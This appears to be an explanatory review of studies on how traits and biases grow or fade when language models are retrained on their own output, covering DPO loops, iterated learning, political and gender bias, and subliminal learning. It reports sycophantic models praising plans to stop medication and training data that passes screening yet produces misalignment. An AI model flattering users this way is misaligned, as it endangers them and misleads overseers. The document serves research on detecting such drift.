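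Before training anything, Abdulhai and colleagues measured a subtler form of drift in conversations between models. In open-ended chats, 99% of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's lines were consistent with what it had said before, but only 62% fitted the persona it had started with. A developer who checks such conversations one reply at a time before training on them could easily miss this drift, because nearly every reply is consistent with the earlier ones.

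## Do a model's traits grow stronger from round to round?

When two copies of a model talk to each other, their language can grow steadily warmer even though their weights stay fixed. If a developer then trains the model on these conversations, the next version might start out warmer and write even warmer conversations. Trait amplification is this growth in a behavioural tendency from one round of training to the next.

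Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether traits grow stronger in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave language models a trait, trained them repeatedly on their own output, and measured the trait after every round. Their main result was that this training is mostly idempotent, meaning that repeating it mostly changes nothing further.

### Seven traits and a threshold

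The seven traits were sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, a superstitious optimism called "lucky", a mystical and effusive tone called "bliss", pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment, which here meant reckless financial advice. To plant a trait, the researchers trained a model on a small set of examples, often only a few dozen. In one sycophancy example, a user plans to replace all their books with rocks, and the assistant calls this a genius move.

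After each round, the model answered twelve questions chosen for the trait. GPT-4o-mini graded every answer from 1 to 100 for the strength of the trait, and separately for coherence. If s(M_j) is the average trait grade after round j, and M_seed is the model in which the researchers first planted the trait, a run counts as amplification when

$$\max_{j\ge 4}\;\big[s(M_j)-s(M_{\text{seed}})\big]\;\ge\;15$$

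A gain of 15 points in a single round is enough if it comes in the fourth round or later. Roe and colleagues chose 15 points so that the threshold would exceed the noise in the grades.

They compared two loops. The restarting loop trains a fresh copy of the initial model in every round, so the trait can carry over only through the text. The continuing loop keeps training the previous round's model, so the trait also carries over through the weights.

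### Copying a trait mostly preserves or loses it

In the supervised fine-tuning experiments, the models replied to single messages about personal dilemmas, and each round trained the initial model on the previous model's replies. The traits mostly held steady or faded. With 250 or 1,000 replies per round, the bliss grade stayed roughly constant, and in some runs the trait persisted for at least 20 rounds without growing.

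The exceptions depended on small differences in setup. The lucky trait grew when the researchers planted it with 24 examples and used 30 or 40 replies per round, but with 26 examples it had almost disappeared by the sixth round.

In another set of experiments, the models wrote free-form documents from neutral openings, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition. Across four models and three traits, amplification occurred in 12 of 270 runs. In the largest model (32 billion parameters), amplification occurred with 30 documents per round but not with 50.

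Roe and colleagues then repeated some of the fine-tuning runs that had shown amplification, changing only the random choices made during sampling and training. When they started from the same model, with the trait already planted, 43 of 170 repeats showed amplification again, and 36 of those 43 involved hopelessness. When they also planted the trait afresh, only 1 of 170 repeats showed amplification.

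That last figure probably overstates how fragile amplification is. For hopelessness, using 16 examples instead of 14 raised the seeded model's grade from just above 5 to above 40. Many of the freshly seeded models therefore never acquired the trait, so there was nothing to amplify. The document runs were also less fragile, and several still showed amplification after changes to the learning rate or batch size.

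### Preferring the latest model

The DPO experiments gave a different result. In each round, the chosen replies came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, regardless of quality. This set-up represents users who always prefer the newest version, perhaps because they have grown used to it.

In the continuing loop, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model became much more superstitious or blissful across many settings, and some runs reached an extreme level of the trait. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly at all. Restarting from the initial model mostly removed the effect. The one exception combined a large dataset with a constant learning rate, but its grade stopped rising after the second round.

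Traits grew reliably only when each round continued from the previous round's weights and used DPO, which contrasts chosen and rejected replies. When the researchers trained one model continuously on its own documents, they found no significant growth. For the hopelessness trait, fine-tuning from the previous model instead of the initial one changed which runs showed amplification but not the overall pattern.

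A short calculation shows why. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, so for any policy

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=0$$

Training a model on a fair sample of its own current replies therefore does not change it consistently in any direction. It changes only because of chance and settings such as temperature.

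When a continuing DPO round starts, the chosen replies come from the policy itself, so their effect averages out to zero and training only makes the initial model's replies less likely. When a restarting round starts, the policy is the initial model, so the effect of the rejected replies averages out instead. Training therefore only makes the previous model's replies more likely, which is much the same as copying them.

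### How the log-odds add up

Suppose a share p of the support assistant's replies open with flattery, and let ℓ = log(p/(1 − p)) be the log-odds. If authorship alone decides the labels, the ideal DPO policy adds a multiple of the difference between the two writers' log-odds to those of the model where the round started. With k for that multiple,

$$\text{restarting:}\quad \ell_j=\ell_0+k\,(\ell_{j-1}-\ell_0)\qquad\qquad \text{continuing:}\quad \ell_j=\ell_{j-1}+k\,(\ell_{j-1}-\ell_0)$$

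Here ℓ₀ is the initial model's value of ℓ. With unlimited training k would be 1/β, but a short round on a hundred pairs stops long before k reaches that value. Restarting from the initial model each round multiplies the distance from that model by k, so the trait fades if k is below 1. Continuing from the latest model multiplies the distance by 1 + k, so the trait grows for any positive k.

If 10% of the initial model's replies and 20% of the seeded model's open with flattery, and k is 0.5, the shares are:

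| Round | Restarting | Continuing |
|---|---|---|
| seeded model | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 14% | 27% |
| 2 | 12% | 41% |
| 3 | 11% | 63% |
| 4 | 10% | 87% |

This simplification treats k as constant, but k may vary in real training. It still fits the findings that restarting usually stopped the growth and that the exception involved more training per round.

Roe and colleagues also tried drawing the rejected replies from a more recent model, the one two rounds back, and the lucky trait still grew reliably. In the formula, this change makes each round's gain k times the previous gain. With k = 0.5, the share of flattering replies would level off at 36% instead of approaching 100%.

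Most on-policy training draws both replies from the current policy, so authorship favors neither reply and any change in a trait depends on the judge. If users' liking for flattery adds a fixed amount b to the log-odds of flattery in every round, the continuing loop reaches ℓ₀ + jb after j rounds, while a loop that restarts and trains equally hard stays at ℓ₀ + b. With b = 0.5, flattery would rise from 10% to 58% after five rounds in the continuing loop, compared with 15% in the restarting one. Restarting limits the damage from a biased judge to that of a single round, but it also discards any useful changes that earlier rounds made to the weights.

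### What the model loses as the trait grows

In the fine-tuning and document runs, text quality usually fell as a trait grew stronger. One model with the "lucky" trait reached nearly the highest possible trait grade with replies made up almost entirely of lucky emojis. Models whose hopelessness trait grew repeated apologies or echoed the question. Roe and colleagues call this trade-off a natural deterrent, because a developer would notice such replies and be unlikely to release the model.

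Sycophancy is a worrying exception. Where it grew during fine-tuning, the replies became repetitive praise but stayed fluent, so a test for broken text could miss the problem. The models called people brave or inspiring for planning to stop their medication or replace surgery with essential oils.

Continual DPO also partly avoids the trade-off. In most of the runs where the lucky or blissful trait grew, coherence grades stayed fairly high, although sentences became very short. For the lucky trait, the researchers measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. It rose along with the trait, so the model was not just repeating one stock phrase. In three runs with more aggressive settings, the branching factor and coherence both fell sharply.

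The difference probably comes from how each loop passes on the trait. In the restarting loop, each new model has to learn the trait from a few dozen replies, so it becomes repetitive if those replies are. Continual DPO carries the weights over from round to round, and its penalty for moving far from the previous model helps preserve fluency while still letting the trait accumulate.

These experiments were small. Most rounds used between a few dozen and a thousand examples, all the chat prompts were single messages, and twelve questions cannot cover all the ways a trait might appear. The models came from only two families, Qwen3 and Llama 3, and the main DPO results came from a single 4-billion-parameter model. The contrast between the two loops has a clear mathematical explanation, so it may well carry over to larger systems, but there is no similar reason to expect the 12-in-270 rate to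 do so.

### The leanings a model starts with

An older theory appears to predict the opposite of Roe and colleagues' main result. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* that repeated learning from a predecessor's output is guaranteed to strengthen bias. They build on iterated learning, the research on language change that also inspired Lu and colleagues' seeded method.

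In their model, a learner starts with a prior P₀(h), its initial belief in each hypothesis h about how to reply. After seeing the previous learner's examples d, it updates this belief by Bayes' rule:

$$P(h\mid d)\;\propto\;p(d\mid h)\,P_0(h)$$

Each learner picks the most probable hypothesis and writes examples for the next learner, which starts with the same prior. Ren and colleagues prove that after enough generations, belief concentrates on a hypothesis where the prior has a peak.

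Suppose each learner must infer whether customers want comfort, in which case 70% of replies are soothing, or facts, in which case 30% are. The prior probability of comfort is 60%, and each learner sees two replies from the previous learner. It picks comfort if both are soothing and facts if both are factual. One of each favors neither hypothesis, so the learner picks comfort, which has the higher prior. A learner that picks comfort is therefore followed by one that picks facts only 9% of the time, while the reverse switch happens 51% of the time. In the long run, 85% of learners pick comfort. A prior of 51% would give the same result, because it would break ties in the same way.

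The amplification happens because each learner chooses the most probable hypothesis. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes an earlier result that Bayesian learners' beliefs converge to the prior. If each learner in the example instead drew a hypothesis at random in proportion to its probability, 60% would believe in comfort in the long run.

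Ren and colleagues tested the theory partly without changing any weights. They showed a language model 20 acronyms with matching word lists, asked for 20 more, used the new ones as the next examples, and repeated the process. Language models tend to favour common words, and the share of acronyms that were common words rose from 20% to about 94%. When the researchers passed on only uncommon ones, the final share was 25%. Choosing which outputs to pass on can therefore counteract a bias, provided someone knows which bias to look for.

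They also ran on-policy DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with another language model as the judge. The replies grew much longer than under ordinary RLHF. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed the growth while keeping helpfulness high, but a stricter instruction reduced helpfulness. This experiment is weaker evidence for the theory because LLM judges often favour long replies.

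The newer experiments conflict with the theory less than they seem to. Roe and colleagues planted traits that the initial model mostly lacked, and their restarting loop returned to that model every round. This kept the prior against each trait fixed, so the theory would predict that the trait fades. A trait should grow if the initial model already leans toward it.

Guo and colleagues passed on 50,000 passages in each round, far more than people see in typical iterated-learning experiments. They expect this much data to slow the growth of a model's biases but not stop it.

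### Political and social bias

Two experiments followed biases that were present from the start. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, divided equally among left-leaning, centre and right-leaning outlets. Each generation then continued passages from the collection to produce the next generation's training text. A classifier labelled 47% of the original GPT-2's articles as right-leaning. That share rose to 54% after training on the balanced articles and to 68% by the sixth generation of synthetic text.

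The generation method probably contributed, because it always continued a given passage the same way and so rarely used less likely wording. The articles also became repetitive and eventually incoherent, which makes the later political labels hard to interpret.

Mixing 10% of the original articles back in each round kept the text coherent and brought the right-leaning share down to 42% by the tenth generation. In another set-up, GPT-2 started from centre articles only. The same mixing again protected the quality of the text, but the centre share still rose from 73% to 88%. Those reference articles were all from the centre too, and reference data can only pull a model towards the balance they contain.

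Wang and colleagues argue that bias growth and model collapse have different causes. In the 2025 published version of their paper, they report simulations in which bias grows without any sampling error. They also examined 9,216 neurons in GPT-2 and found 3,243 whose weights tracked political bias and 1,033 whose weights tracked text quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, and about 364 would be expected if the groups were unrelated. This overlap is consistent with separate causes but doesn't show what they are.

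In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) compared how restarting and continuing affect a social bias. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on biographies from 28 professions, then had it write new ones for five rounds. The model either continued the opening of a human-written biography or followed three human-written examples.

To measure bias, they asked the model to identify people's professions from real biographies of men and women. The gap score in the table averages the squared differences between the model's accuracy for men and for women, so a higher score means more bias. The general knowledge score is the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test, which was 42.1% at the start.

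| Source of new biographies | Loop | Gap at start | Gap, round 1 | Gap, round 5 | General knowledge, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| human opening | restarting | 13.18 | 17.51 | 17.92 | 39.1% |
| human opening | continuing | 13.18 | 15.84 | 19.38 | 32.1% |
| three examples | restarting | 13.18 | 16.39 | 18.90 | 37.3% |
| three examples | continuing | 13.18 | 16.36 | 13.45 | 24.6% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows more under continued training. The rows with human openings support this, but the final difference is small. With three examples, the restarted model ended with the larger gap, although the continuing model's gap had risen to 18.82 by the second round before falling.

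That fall could reflect lost ability rather than greater fairness. The model's general knowledge dropped to the level of guessing, and its accuracy at identifying professions fell from 80% to 72%. A model that identifies professions less accurately for everyone can have a smaller gap between men and women. Developers who track bias therefore need to track ability as well.

Restarting did not prevent the bias, but most of the increase came in the first round when the new biographies continued human openings. The gap then fluctuated without a clear trend. Training on synthetic text seems more likely to introduce the bias once than to compound it, although a single very small model is weak evidence either way.

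### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A trait can pass from one model to another even if a developer removes every reply that shows it. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. In one experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and trained a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes said the cat.

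*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect depends heavily on the training method. LoRA fine-tunes a model by freezing its weights and learning a small correction to them. A setting called the rank limits how complex the correction can be. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the weights, the effect disappeared.

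It also depended on the system prompt. One student, trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when given that prompt and in 1% when given Qwen's default prompt. A support assistant often has the same system prompt in training and in use, so a developer who tests it with a different one could miss a trait that customers would see.

Nief and colleagues call the effect fragile, and their results support this for the open models they studied. Cloud and colleagues found stronger and more consistent effects in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check whether the same explanation applies. These experiments also didn't repeat the process over several rounds, so they don't show that a hidden trait would grow.

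The concern about filtering extends beyond the extreme case of random numbers. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Filtering individual replies therefore can't replace testing the trained model's behaviour after each round.
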